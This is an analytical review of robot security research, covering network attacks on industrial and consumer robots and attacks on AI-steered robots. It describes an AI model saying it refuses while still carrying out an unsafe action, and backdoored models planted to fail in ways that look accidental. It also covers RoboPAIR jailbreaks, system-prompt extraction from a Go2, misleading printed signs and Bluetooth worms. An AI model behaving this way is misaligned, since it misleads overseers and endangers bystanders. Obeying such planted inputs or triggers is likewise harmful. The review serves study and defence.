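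To test the safety requirement, the team changed the pendant's screen to show that the motors were off and the arm was in manual mode. The motors were actually on, and the arm was in automatic mode, ready to run whatever program the attacker had loaded. A worker who trusted the screen might walk up to the arm.

ABB objected in a reply that Maggi and colleagues added to their report in May 2017. The company explained that the display is for information only and isn't part of the safety system. Regulations require guards around the robot's working space, and anyone who enters that space in automatic mode triggers a protective stop, whatever the screen shows. The researchers answered that some users don't follow those regulations, and cited their own survey of robot users. The survey is weak evidence. Only 20 of the 50 people they approached replied, and 11 of those had only academic experience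 of industrial robots. About 60% had customised their safety measures, but the paper's examples include sensors that track people, which may well make an installation safer.

ABB is probably right about a properly guarded arm, because the false screen removes one warning but leaves the protective stop in place. The attack becomes dangerous where a gate switch is missing or bypassed, and perhaps with collaborative robots, which have no gate. The team had no access to YuMi, a collaborative robot from ABB, so it couldn't test that second case. It read the software of YuMi's pendant instead and found signs that software alone could switch the robot between manual and automatic mode, whereas the IRB 140 uses a key switch wired to the safety board. Maggi and colleagues also write that they changed the true state of a robot in an installation that broke the rules, but neither publication describes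 that test.

The integrity attack was the most destructive, and the researchers didn't carry it out. Calibration values tell the controller how to turn a sensor reading into a joint angle. If a joint is at 30 degrees and an attacker shifts the stored value by 10, the controller calculates an angle of 40 degrees. When the motors start, it swings the joint 10 degrees the wrong way to correct the apparent error. A large enough shift could drive the arm into itself or past its mechanical limits. The researchers placed false calibration files on the controller but didn't start the arm. They showed the files to the technician who normally ran it, and the technician confirmed that the effect would be destructive. They also read the code that should stop an arm when it moves unexpectedly and concluded that an intruder could get around its checks.

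Their reasons were that the arm was expensive and that safety rules barred any experiment whose outcome they couldn't forecast well. The prediction is credible because it rests on real files and the judgment of someone who knew the machine, but nobody saw the arm break.

The team considered its robot typical because manufacturers follow the same standards and use similar designs. That argument applies to the classes of attack but not to the individual flaws, which the team warned other makers' controllers may not share.

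### Altered safety settings and a screwdriver

While the Milan team worked on a caged arm, Cerrudo and Apa of the security firm IOActive examined robots that share space with people. They counted nearly 50 flaws in products from six makers. Many robots had services that anyone could use without a password, sent data unencrypted, or let strangers install software. They stressed that this was a quick survey and far from a full audit.

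In August 2017, Apa took one case further in IOActive's *Exploiting Industrial Collaborative Robots*, which describes an attack on the UR3, UR5 and UR10 arms from Universal Robots. These arms depend on safety settings that limit force, momentum and speed and define virtual planes the arm may not cross. The company that installs the robot chooses the settings after a risk assessment and locks them with a password. By combining six flaws, Apa could replace the settings over the network, disable the virtual planes and the emergency buttons, and then move the joints at a speed of his choosing. Installers often write down a checksum, a number computed from the settings, to detect later changes, but Apa's altered settings produced the same checksum.

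Collaborative robots rely on force limits stored as settings, which protect people only if an intruder who takes over the controller cannot rewrite them, whereas a physical fence would remain in place. Apa ran the demonstration on the manufacturer's simulator, using the robot's own core software, so it is stronger evidence of control over the settings than of how a physical arm would behave. On the danger to people, IOActive cited a Canadian laboratory's finding that even the UR5 could fracture a skull.

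The demonstration the public remembers used a much weaker robot. Dark Reading's *How to Hack a Robot* lists the Alpha 2, a small humanoid from UBTECH, among the robots the firm tested. In a video from that August, a hacked Alpha 2 stabs a tomato with a screwdriver. The video is good evidence that an intruder could direct the robot's arm. But nobody measured the force, and a tomato offers little resistance, so the video is poor evidence of what the arm could do to a person.

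Researchers have also shown that robots can be used for extortion. According to IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), the firm infected SoftBank's NAO and Pepper robots in 2018 with ransomware that disrupted them and disabled their factory reset. Mayoral-Vilches and others later infected Universal Robots industrial arms with ransomware called Akerbeltz.

### Two advisories from 2026

Nine years after Apa's attack, Universal Robots announced another serious flaw, this time in its arms' network service. Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) gives the flaw a CVSS score of 9.8. The service passed text from the network to the operating system without filtering it, so an attacker could run commands on the robot's computer. The flaw affects versions of the PolyScope 5 software before 5.25.1. GCVE (2026), a European database of flaws, reproduces CISA's assessment that attackers could automate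 the exploit.

Vera Mens of the security company Claroty found the vulnerability. Universal Robots notes that its arms are not meant to be reachable from the internet and that a company firewall normally prevents it. Mens told SecurityWeek (*Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking*) that factory networks are often "flat", with no internal barriers, so an attacker who gets into any machine there can probably reach the robots. In Mens's view, the least severe outcome is control of a single arm, which might endanger people, and the worst is the loss of a whole fleet and the equipment attached to it.

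Neither the advisory nor the article reports a test that moved an arm. Universal Robots described a compromise of the controller but didn't state whether the power and force limits would still hold. This is the most important question for people working beside the arm, and Apa's 2017 result is a reason to ask it, though the software has changed since.

The 2026 advisory on the lockout and live-session flaws in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 patrol robot describes a different kind of access, in which an intruder takes the operator's place. The physical danger then depends on what the robot's own app lets an operator do and on any equipment the customer has mounted on the robot.

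### An AI agent and 38 flaws

In a March 2026 study, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues make the broader claim that AI has removed the need for expertise. Most of the team works for Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that sells robot security. They gave their AI agent, CAI, a robot's product name and access to the robot, but no documentation or earlier research. The agent looked for interfaces, tried attacks and helped to write working test programs. People guided it throughout and intervened when a test was about to reach a manufacturer's cloud.

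The three robots were Hookii's Neomow mower, the Hypershell X exoskeleton and the HOBOT S7 Pro window cleaner. The team listed 38 flaws and rated 30 of them high or critical. The evidence for the flaws varies.

| Robot | Flaws | Confirmed by working tests | Inferred, or seen only once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hookii mower | 9 | Root access without a password; the ability to send commands to any connected mower | None marked as such |
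| Hypershell exoskeleton | 12 | Access to owners' data and to the maker's support mailbox | Two errors in handling incoming data, one of which might reverse a motor setting; a weak pairing secret; database logins that nobody tried |
| HOBOT window cleaner | 17 | 16 commands without a login, including movement, motor control and factory reset; acceptance of unsigned firmware data | A debugging port that is probably open; a leak of another maker's product data, seen once |

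Two of the window cleaner's 17 entries concern data protection, such as the lack of any way to request one's data, and are not software flaws in the usual sense.

The physical findings are strongest for the window cleaner, which carried out motor commands that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues sent it. Their warning that an attacker could cut its suction is an inference from those tests. They don't describe trying it on glass, and the 70-metre range they give comes from the radio module's datasheet. They found a list of 177 commands in the exoskeleton's app, some of which control the motors, but they report no test in which a stranger's command moved a wearer's legs. They also don't report making another owner's mower move, which would have been reckless and probably illegal.

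The comparison with human experts is the weakest part of the paper. The agent took about 7 hours in all, against an estimated 33 for a traditional expert assessment, and the team presents this as a speed-up of three to five times. The 7 hours cover only active analysis, until the agent had validated most of the flaws. The paper mentions only one human-led assessment for comparison, by an outside team that took about 5 hours on the exoskeleton and got similar results. The abstract states that the 38 flaws would once have required months of specialised research, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's own estimate of 33 hours.

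The claim that anyone could now do this also goes beyond the experiment, since the people guiding the agent included some of the most experienced robot hackers. A fair test would give the tool to people who had never attacked a robot. They might well succeed, because many of the flaws were as basic as a missing password and AI agents have become more capable since the work was done around the end of 2025.

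### How makers have responded

ABB confirmed the flaws that the Milan team reported, patched or mitigated all of them, and published an advisory before the paper came out. It defended the poor protection of stored passwords as intended, explaining that user accounts were there more to prevent mistakes than to keep intruders out. eWON, the maker of the remote-maintenance router, also fixed a flaw that the team had found.

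IOActive had less success with the findings it reported to robot makers in January 2017. According to Drives & Controls, Rethink Robotics appeared to have patched the major problems in its Baxter and Sawyer robots by February. Universal Robots had not, and IOActive (2017) noted in August that every issue it had reported was still unfixed in the version from May. IOActive published the technical details anyway. In 2026, it wrote that four of the six makers had replied. Two promised fixes that never came, and one flaw was patched more than a year later.

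Publishing details of an unpatched flaw puts pressure on the maker and warns customers, but it also helps attackers. Universal Robots has since changed its conduct, whatever the reason. It now has a policy for coordinating disclosure, and in 2026 it announced the flaw Claroty had reported, together with a fix, and thanked Claroty. For owners who couldn't update at once, it recommended switching the service off or limiting it to trusted computers.

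Makers of consumer robots can be harder to reach. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried to contact all three companies before publication, and Hypershell replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports or external security research submissions". The team chose not to request CVE identifiers for any of the 38 flaws because it believes the CVE system does little to get flaws fixed. As a result, owners who search the public databases for these robots won't find the flaws there.

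Factory robots may not receive a fix even after it is published. Quarta and colleagues explain that operators put off updates for fear of downtime, which a FANUC executive has said can cost up to $20,000 per minute in lost profit, and that industrial robots stay in service far longer than ordinary computers.

### From access to injury

These studies can't show what share of robots is insecure, because researchers choose which robots to attack and have little to publish if they find nothing. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that three products can't represent a market, although their work on Unitree's humanoids found similar weaknesses. The number of known flaws also depends mostly on how hard researchers look. Alias Robotics' *Penetration Testing Universal Robots* reports that five flaws in Universal Robots' arms were on public record before one concentrated exercise and more than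 80 after it.

Trend Micro, IOActive, Claroty and Alias Robotics all sell security products or services, so they benefit when robots look dangerous. This is some reason to discount the firms' own estimates, such as the time saved by an AI agent, but little reason to doubt a working test, especially one that the manufacturer has confirmed, as ABB and Universal Robots did.

The larger gap in this research is between showing that an intruder can move a robot and showing that the movement can hurt someone. Bonaci's operator moved rubber blocks, and the Alpha 2 stabbed a tomato. A rare exception to the absence of people is the reporter who agreed to lie in the path of a hijacked mower for a journalistic demonstration. Researchers have good ethical reasons to keep people away, but they could put a force sensor or a crash-test dummy in the worker's place, which none of the studies described here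 did.

Laboratory assessments also seldom test the protection around a robot. A finished factory cell may have light curtains, gate switches and a safety controller from another manufacturer, while a laboratory robot often has only what came with it. ABB's reply to the Milan team relied on this difference, and nobody has settled the dispute by attacking a complete, correctly installed cell while it was running.

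The same caution may make the results understate the danger in other respects. A saboteur would be willing to break a $75,000 installation and would have no reason to consult a technician. The Milan team also examined only standard equipment, leaving out add-ons such as third-party grippers, which connect to the arm's internal wiring and which the team suspected could give attackers another way in.

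## Experiments on robots steered by AI models

Researchers in the laboratory assessments had to find a flaw, such as a missing password, before they could move a robot. When an AI model controls a robot, an attacker can also steer it through its ordinary inputs: what people say to it, what its cameras see and the examples the model was trained on. Since 2024, researchers have used each of these to make robots misbehave.

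### From words and images to movement

Some robots use a language model as a planner. The model receives a description of the robot and a list of functions it may call, such as walking a set distance or taking a picture, followed by the user's request. It outputs a sequence of function calls, which ordinary software carries out. In 2024, the voice assistant of the Unitree Go2 had 24 such functions. The model doesn't control the motors directly, so a harmful plan can only combine things the robot can already do.

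A vision-language-action model outputs the next few movements directly as numbers, so it needs no list of functions. For a single arm, each movement usually consists of seven numbers: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. The model learns from recorded demonstrations of an arm performing a task, paired with the camera images and the instruction.

A conventional robot can misread a camera image, but it doesn't take orders from one. A language model receives its maker's instructions, the user's request and any writing in the camera's view as one input, so it can mistake that writing for an instruction. Makers train models to give some of these sources more weight, but this is a learned tendency and much weaker than a login check. A vision-language-action model calculates each movement from the image, so a printed pattern that means nothing to a person can shift the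 robot's arm. An attacker can also plant a backdoor in a model during training.

### What an attack success rate measures

Researchers usually report the results of these experiments as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeeded. To interpret it, a reader needs to know how many attempts there were, how often the robot fails without an attack, and what the researchers counted as success.

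Many tests on physical robots are small. *CertVLA* (2026), a study of a defence against printed patterns, ran its pick-and-place task on a real arm for 10 trials. If an attack succeeds in all 10 trials, the result is still compatible with a true success rate as low as about 69%. At that rate, ten successes in a row would happen about once in 40 experiments (0.69¹⁰ ≈ 0.025), which is the usual cut-off for a 95% interval. With 30 successes in 30 trials, the lower limit rises to 88%. The calculation assumes independent trials, and giving a robot the same sentence five times reveals less than giving it five different sentences.

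The robot's own failures can also inflate an attack's success rate. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports tests of printed patterns on a vision-language-action model in LIBERO, a set of simulated handling tasks. The attack succeeded in 100% of runs when the researchers had full access to the model, and in 79% or 86% without it, depending on the kind of pattern. But this measure also counts runs the robot would have failed anyway, so it gave 23.5% with no pattern and 39.5% with a harmless one. A fairer measure includes only the 60.5% of runs that would have succeeded with the harmless pattern. Without access to the model, the attack made roughly 66% to 77% of those fail.

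The studies differ most in how they define success. Gong and colleagues propose testing at four levels: the model's written reply, its plan, movement in simulation, and movement of a real robot. A harmful plan can still fail if the arm can't reach the target, the grip slips or a protective stop halts the robot. An 80% success rate for plans is therefore a weaker finding than the same rate for real movements.

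### Persuading the model to accept a harmful request

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets past this training. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) introduced RoboPAIR, a program that searches for jailbreaks automatically. One language model rewrites the harmful request, and the robot's model answers. Two more models score the answer, one for harmfulness and one for whether the robot could execute it. The first model uses the scores to try again, up to ten times. The execution check matters because an earlier method for chatbots often produced only text about a harmful act, or calls to functions the robot didn't have.

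The RoboPAIR experiments covered three systems, with seven harmful tasks per system and five trials per task. The tasks for the two robots included hitting a person, blocking an emergency exit and covert surveillance.

| System | What the attacker could access | Success of a plain harmful request | Success of RoboPAIR | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins, a self-driving model | The whole model | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 | A harmful driving plan |
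| Jackal, a wheeled robot with a GPT-4o planner | The model, its instructions and the system's design, but not the low-level controls | 1 of 35 | 35 of 35 | Robot actions that served the harmful task |
| Go2, a robot dog with GPT-3.5 | Spoken requests only | 3 of 35 | 35 of 35 | The requested movement |

The 35 trials were five repeats of each of seven tasks. If all 35 were independent, a perfect score would put the true rate above about 90%. If the repeats of a task always turned out alike, only seven results would be independent, and the lower limit would be 59%. The count also treats a search of up to ten rounds as one attempt.

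The Go2 result is the strongest because the robot moved, although some of the movements were harmless in themselves. "Delivering a bomb" meant walking forward one metre and sitting down. The experiment shows that the model would act on a request with a stated harmful purpose, but the test didn't require the robot to be capable of the harm.

A simpler method worked almost as well. After the Go2 refused a harmful request, the researchers asked for the same movements without mentioning the purpose, and it complied in 34 of 35 trials. Robey and colleagues conclude that such robots are "fundamentally unaligned", even when nobody is trying to deceive them. That may be too harsh, since a robot dog has to obey ordinary movement commands to be useful. But the result shows that checking the wording of requests can't be enough, because the danger often depends on who is in the way or what the robot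 is carrying.

The functions the model could call on the Go2 included one that turned off the robot's obstacle avoidance. The researchers got the model to call it before walking, and the robot would then collide with anything in its path. The other attacks in this section leave the robot's built-in limits in place, but this one removed a limit using only words. A maker can prevent this by not giving the model access to such functions.

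The Go2 attack still needed preparation. The team first got the robot to reveal the hidden instructions its maker had given the model. They then used those instructions to develop their requests on a computer, and read the results aloud into the robot's phone app. A stranger would have needed the owner's phone or some other way into the app. Reviewers disagree about how demanding such attacks are. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes them as requiring heavy computation and significant access to the model, while Gong and colleagues list RoboPAIR among the attacks that need only the ability to send requests. Spoken requests were enough on the Go2, but the team could prepare them as it did only because the robot had leaked its instructions.

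The perfect scores belong to 2024. OpenAI has since replaced both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o with much more capable models, and the scores can't show how often the same method would work on a current robot. Later research has looked for ways around refusals instead of through them. Gong and colleagues describe several examples:

- *BadRobot*, by Zhang and colleagues, found that a robot can refuse in words while carrying out the unsafe action.
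- *Blindfold* (2026) turns a harmful goal into steps that each look harmless, which defeats a check that considers one step at a time.
- *SABER* (2026) makes small, plausible changes to the wording of ordinary tasks. These change the movements of a vision-language-action model, and there is no harmful request for it to refuse.

In another cited 2026 experiment, a compromised robot led the robots working with it to act unsafely. Defences have not kept up with these attacks. Most come from work on chatbots, and their developers test whether the model's text is safe. *BadRobot* showed that this does not reliably predict what the robot does.

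### Misleading text and objects in the robot's view

An attacker may be able to steer a robot without talking to it, by placing a printed sign where its camera will see it. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tests this attack on models that read images. It assumes that the attacker can't touch the robot or its network, but can try signs on the same model beforehand. It also assumes that the attacker knows the robot's task and the instructions its maker gave the model. The leak from the Go2 suggests that this last assumption is reasonable.

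The team used a language model to suggest short phrases and then searched for the best combination of phrase and colours. Wording mattered more than colour. In one test with GPT-4o, signs worked 6% of the time with optimised colours but poorly chosen words, 26% with well-chosen words in plain colours, and 73% when both were optimised.

For the physical test, a model steered a small camera-equipped vehicle by giving commands such as "stop". The team blocked its way with a second vehicle, so the right command was to stop. They then put a sign either on the second vehicle or beside the path, and varied the lighting and positions.

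| Model | Wrongly ordered forward, no sign | Sign on the obstacle | Sign beside the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 88% | 93% |
| InternVL, a smaller open model | 17% | 54% | 42% |

The more capable model was easier to fool, perhaps because it reads text better. In one case GPT-4o wrote that the vehicle could crash if it moved forward, then cited the sign as a reason to go. The percentages are rates of wrong commands in response to photographs taken from the vehicle's position, not collision rates. The team also ran one complete control loop in simulation, with a drone choosing between two roofs. A sign diverted it to the dangerous roof in 92% of runs, and without the sign it always chose the safe one.

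Burbano and colleagues also tested how much the attacker has to know about the scene. Signs tailored to a single camera view worked 84% of the time on that view but only 48% of the time on new views. Signs tuned for many views worked 73% of the time on those views and 71% on new ones. An attacker could therefore prepare a useful sign for a hospital corridor without knowing exactly where the delivery robot will turn.

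Attacks through written text are hard to defend against without making the robot worse at its job. A robot that ignored all writing would be immune to them, but it would also miss a notice about a wet floor. A household robot could accept instructions only from a list of residents, but Burbano and colleagues point out that no such list exists for a public street.

*PI3D* (2026), cited by Gong and colleagues, extends the idea to three-dimensional scenes by calculating where to place an object with writing on it so that the writing stays legible to a moving camera. In *AdvGrasp*, Wang and colleagues altered only the shape of objects to make a robot's grip on them less stable. A dropped object could injure someone underneath if it is heavy enough.

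### Image patterns that disturb movement

A pattern that contains no text or other message can make a vision-language-action model produce the wrong movement. The attacker repeatedly adjusts an image so that the model's output moves further from the correct movement, or closer to one the attacker has chosen, and then prints the image. This is easiest with a copy of the model, and anyone can download some models, such as OpenVLA. Without a copy, the attacker develops the pattern on another model and hopes that it also works on the target.

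*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports some of the best-supported physical results. The team ran OpenVLA on an industrial arm with an overhead camera and repeated each of two tasks 50 times with a printed pattern in view and 50 times without. The pattern reduced the success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on the other. The first drop is large even allowing for chance, with 95% intervals of about 58% to 84% without the pattern and 5% to 24% with it.

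*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) reports a smaller test with similar results. A robot arm put a toy duck in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials, but in only 5 of 20 when an attack pattern was in view. A defence raised this to 16 of 20.

These experiments only made the arm fail. *Hidden in Plain Sight* went further with a Franka arm that was putting a slice of bread in a basket. When the researchers held the printed pattern in front of the camera, the arm moved to a pose they had chosen and stayed there. It resumed the task when they removed the pattern and returned to the same pose when they showed the pattern again. The demonstration covers one task and gives no success rate, but it is good evidence that a pattern can direct an arm as well as confuse it.

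The attacker must get the pattern into view, and the arm's movement may hide it. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested how much visibility matters, using a specially made object. The object cut task success by 14% to 19% when one camera saw it and by 31% to 40% when three did. The cameras on the robot's wrists were more vulnerable than the one above the table, probably because the model relies on them more. Many robots use several cameras, and these results suggest that an attacker can interfere with a robot without affecting all of them.

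Some newer models write out their reasoning as a plan before they move. Printed patterns can corrupt that text too, as in *TRAP* (2026), which Gong and colleagues cite. In another 2026 experiment, Trinh and colleagues changed only the written plan, not the image or the instruction, and the robot performed worse. A monitor that reads such plans might detect the change, but only if the text determines what the arm does.

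A failed task is not necessarily dangerous, but an error that is harmless when an arm is reaching for a toy duck might injure someone when it is handling a pan of hot oil. The physical tests described here measured completed tasks or showed that the arm moved as intended. They did not measure how hard or fast a disturbed arm might hit someone.

### Backdoors planted in training

An attacker plants a backdoor earlier, while the model is being trained or adapted to a job. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025; presented at the robotics conference IROS in 2026) describes an attack on a system in which many robots share one language model on a central server. The shared model stays unchanged, and for each kind of work, such as kitchen tasks, an engineer tunes a small extra set of numbers that steers it towards suitable plans. The team planted the backdoor in those numbers, so inspecting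 the shared model would not reveal it.

The attacker must supply the tuning examples or have access to the tuning itself before the robot is delivered, and must later get a chosen word into a request to the robot. They don't need access to its hardware or to the central model. A supplier or an insider is more likely to meet these conditions than a passer-by, though a company that buys robots might easily leave the tuning to a contractor.

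Al Nahian and colleagues tested seven language models. The attack scored between 97% and 100% when the trigger word was present, and at least 99.4% of the output was free of harmful steps when it was absent. In a household simulator, the compromised planners did ordinary chores about as well as clean ones on average, so an owner who tried the robot on its usual work would be unlikely to notice the compromise.

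The team also trained models to respond to ten or twenty different words, so that an attacker can switch to another if somebody discovers one. With words picked by hand, up to 72% of random other words also set off the harmful plan, which would soon expose the backdoor. A method that learned which words to use reduced this to 2.5% or less.

The scores are for written plans and include partial credit. The harmful plan had three steps: find a knife, pick it up and cut a hand. Each step was worth a third of the score, but the first two are normal in a kitchen, so a plan for slicing vegetables could have scored 67%. Partial credit matters little here because even the lowest score was 97.3%, which means that at most about 8% of the plans missed a step.

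For the physical demonstration, the researchers mounted a UR5e collaborative arm with a gripper on a wheeled base and placed a camera overhead. They set out toy fruit, a cutting board, a toy knife and a toy hand on a table. They then asked the robot to serve an apple, adding the chosen word to the request. The model produced a plan to put the apple on the board, pick up the knife and cut the hand, and the robot carried it out.

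The team does not report how many trials it ran, so the demonstration shows that a robot can execute such a plan but not how reliably. The attack also required a robot that could already handle a knife and find a hand. It changed only the plan, so any speed and force limits in the arm's controller would have stayed in place. Al Nahian and colleagues write that the threat "can be fatal", which may be true of a real knife, but a demonstration with a toy knife is weak evidence for it.

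Press coverage made the result sound broader than it was. The headline of *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* (Koetsier, 2026) referred to a humanoid, although the robot was a wheeled arm. The article also reported nearly 100% success "across various robot models", but that figure came from seven language models, and the researchers showed only one robot.

A backdoor can also make a robot fail in a way that looks accidental. In *TrapVLA*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language-action models to make one of four mistakes when an ordinary-sounding phrase appeared in the instruction: closing the gripper too early, closing it beside the object, opening it too early, or releasing the object in the wrong place. The attacker chose the size and direction of the error in advance. They counted an attack as successful only if the gripper opened or closed near the chosen point, a stricter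 test than whether the task failed.

The main difficulty was that a model tends to ignore the phrase when the altered demonstrations look almost the same as normal ones. In one example, the team had changed only 23 movements of a long recording. Liu and colleagues solved this problem by pairing each altered recording with its normal version and training the model on the difference. In simulation, this produced the chosen error in 87% to 99% of trials with OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA, while simpler methods often failed completely. With π0.5, a newer model, the rates were 81% to 99%, but a simple method did almost as well, so an attacker might not need the pairing technique for every model.

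The team then used π0.5 to control a real arm that moved a toy-sized eggplant or cup, and ran 30 trials for each condition. The backdoor produced the chosen error in 93% to 100% of trials, depending on the condition. The lowest result, 28 of 30, has a 95% interval of about 78% to 99%. Without the trigger phrase, the compromised robot completed 28 of 30 trials with the eggplant and all 30 with the cup, compared with 29 and 30 for a clean model.

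The attacker needs control of the training data and the training method, and must also get the phrase into an instruction. Since the phrases are ordinary, a user might say one by chance, which could set off the fault with no attacker present or lead somebody to discover it. A cup released a few centimetres too soon would look like an ordinary mistake. This is an example of the problem Europol's researchers foresaw, in which police can't tell a malfunction from an attack.

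It is uncertain how likely anyone is to gain such control. Gong and colleagues note that backdoor attacks typically depend on control of the training process. But robot developers often start from a general model that someone else trained on data from across the internet. Sinha and colleagues warn that developers may inherit a backdoor from such a model, because they can rarely see all the data. Retraining doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. Gong and colleagues cite *INFUSE* (2026), a backdoor designed to survive later tuning by the robot's owner. Other backdoors respond to an object instead of a word, as in the earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues, so the attacker doesn't need access to the conversation.

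### Which routes researchers have tested well

The review by Gong and colleagues, last updated in June 2026, started from 290 papers and kept 96. It lists 25 studies of security risks at the level of the AI model. Eight tamper with the model or its training, eight manipulate its instructions or other text, seven manipulate its visual input, and two concern robots that learn the wrong goal without any attacker. The list is a representative selection, so these numbers are only a rough guide to how much work exists.

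Attacks through words assume the least access. In seven of the eight studies of these attacks, the attacker only sends inputs to the model, while seven of the eight studies of tampering assume full access to it. Attacks through words are therefore the better-tested route for an outsider. Backdoors have good laboratory evidence, but few owners may ever face an attacker with the access they require.

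The evidence is weaker for attacks that use misleading text in a robot's surroundings. Only about four of the 25 studies deal with them, and Gong and colleagues rate the effect as medium in three of those and high in nearly all the other studies. They base these ratings on each team's own results, because the studies used different robots, tasks and definitions of success and so cannot be compared directly.

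There is even less evidence from real robots. Gong and colleagues find that most evaluations use simulation, stored data or a few types of robot. A simulated camera, for example, may not reproduce glare. The physical results above are not obviously weaker than the simulated ones. TrapVLA did at least as well on a real arm as in simulation, and *CHAI*'s signs worked about as well in a hallway as on recorded road scenes. But the researchers arranged these scenes themselves and used one or two simple tasks, which probably helped the attacks. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* reports a useful measure called the "transfer rate", the share of an attack's effect in simulation that remains on a physical robot.

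Researchers have tested few complete products. Of the systems described here, only the Go2 was a commercial robot running its maker's assistant. Gong and colleagues also point to risks that appear only when trustworthy parts work together, and to world models, which generate simulated surroundings for training robots and could pass on poisoned data. Long tasks are another gap in the research. Small errors could build up over an hour of work until the robot does something harmful, and a check applied to each movement separately might never stop the robot.

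## Experiments on reaching other robots, networks and buildings

A compromised robot can help an attacker reach other robots, the network it connects to, or the building it is in. The evidence is strongest for spread to other robots. A researcher has made one real humanoid robot take over another, and the manufacturer paid him for the report and blocked part of the attack route. Experiments at locked doors involved only a few real people and no hacked robots. The best-known network experiment stopped before breaking into anything.

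### UniPwn and the shared key

A worm has to find its next victim, get in without human help and run itself there. A robot's Bluetooth set-up can allow the first two steps. A new robot isn't on the Wi-Fi yet, so its owner's phone sends it the network's name and password over Bluetooth Low Energy. The robot has to accept these messages from a phone it has never connected to before. Unless the maker adds a proper check, it will also accept them from an attacker's laptop or another robot.

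On 20 September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed that several Unitree robots did not effectively check who was connecting to them. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes their attack, UniPwn. The robots encrypted their Bluetooth messages, but they all used the same keys, which Makris had published in July. The login relied on those keys too, so anyone who had them could pass as an authorised user. The software that handled the Wi-Fi details did not filter them, so an attacker could use them to run commands with root access.

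The robots all share one key, just as all Hookii mowers shared one login, so an infected robot can enter the next without an internet connection or help from the worm's author. The flaw affected two four-legged robots, the Go2 and B2, and two humanoids, the G1 and H1. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, it affected several models because Unitree derives the firmware of all its models from the same code. The record gives the flaw a severity score of 7.3.

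The evidence for a worm is weaker than the evidence for the break-in. The program that Makris and Finisterre published only restarts a robot, and IEEE Spectrum's account includes no test in which one robot infected another. Their argument that a worm could spread is still good, because all of these robots have the Bluetooth radio that the attack needs. Makris also warned that an intruder could hide a program in the robot's start-up routine and block new firmware, which would prevent the owner from removing the worm by updating.

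The two researchers had contacted Unitree in May 2025, and the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, nine days after the disclosure, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. In the meantime, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches of Alias Robotics advised owners to turn off Bluetooth and keep the robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network.

Shared secrets remained a problem. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) warns that attackers could obtain the key material that protects firmware updates across Unitree's whole range as of 26 February 2026. A tampered update could spread further than a Bluetooth worm, but nobody had publicly shown how to deliver such an update.

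### UniBLEed and the test with two robots

Olivier Laflamme's attack on the G1 EDU, the developer version of Unitree's G1 humanoid, is called UniBLEed. He spent about three months on it and published it on 27 August 2026. The Russian security magazine Хакер reports in *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) that he reproduced the flaws on four robots.

By then each robot had its own key. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, explains that any nearby device could request from a G1 an encrypted copy of its key, which only Unitree's cloud could decrypt. The cloud decrypted it for anyone with a free Unitree account, without checking whether the robot belonged to that account. Laflamme used the key to reach the Wi-Fi set-up software, where a memory error let him gain root access to the computer that runs the robot's motors, camera and speaker. He found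 a separate way in from the local network, through the robot's chatbot service.

| | UniPwn (2025) | UniBLEed (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| The key | The same on every robot | One for each robot, but the cloud gave it to any account |
| What the attacker needed within Bluetooth range | The published keys | A free Unitree account and access to the cloud |
| Evidence of spread | An argument from how the flaw works | One G1 took over another in the same room |
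| Maker's response | A promise of updates, after publication | A cloud fix before publication and new firmware soon after |

UniBLEed was easier to stop because it relied on the cloud. In July 2026, Unitree added the missing ownership check on its servers, so owners did not have to install anything. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) quotes Laflamme as saying that this breaks his demonstration. Unitree could not have stopped a UniPwn worm this way, because such a worm would never contact the company's servers.

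Fixing the flaws in the robot itself required new firmware. Until an owner installs it, someone who already has the robot's key, or controls an account linked to the robot, could still use them. At the end of August, The Hacker News could not confirm which version contained the fixes. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Laflamme has since said that Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that it reportedly blocks the attack, though he hasn't checked this himself. Paganini puts the reward for the two attacks at $5,000, while Modern Robotics & A.I. gives $6,700. Laflamme called the cooperation close to ideal, a marked change from Makris's experience a year earlier.

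Laflamme's test shows that one G1 can infect another, but with only two robots it can't show how far an outbreak would spread. An outbreak grows only if each infected robot passes the worm to more than one other on average. Hypothetically, if the attack worked on half the robots within range, a robot that met six others would infect three of them on average, and the outbreak would grow. If each infected robot met only one other, it would infect that robot only half the time, and the outbreak would soon die out.

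Most of Unitree's humanoids are probably closer to the second case. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that the company shipped over 5,500 humanoids in 2025, more than any other maker. heise's *39C3* cites security researchers' estimate that over 50,000 G1 robots have been sold, which is hard to reconcile with Xinhua's figure unless the estimate includes other products. Even if the higher number is right, most robots around the world would be out of Bluetooth range of each other. The danger is greater where owners keep many robots together, as in a warehouse, a university laboratory or a trade fair. A rental company that moves robots between such places could carry the worm from one to the next.

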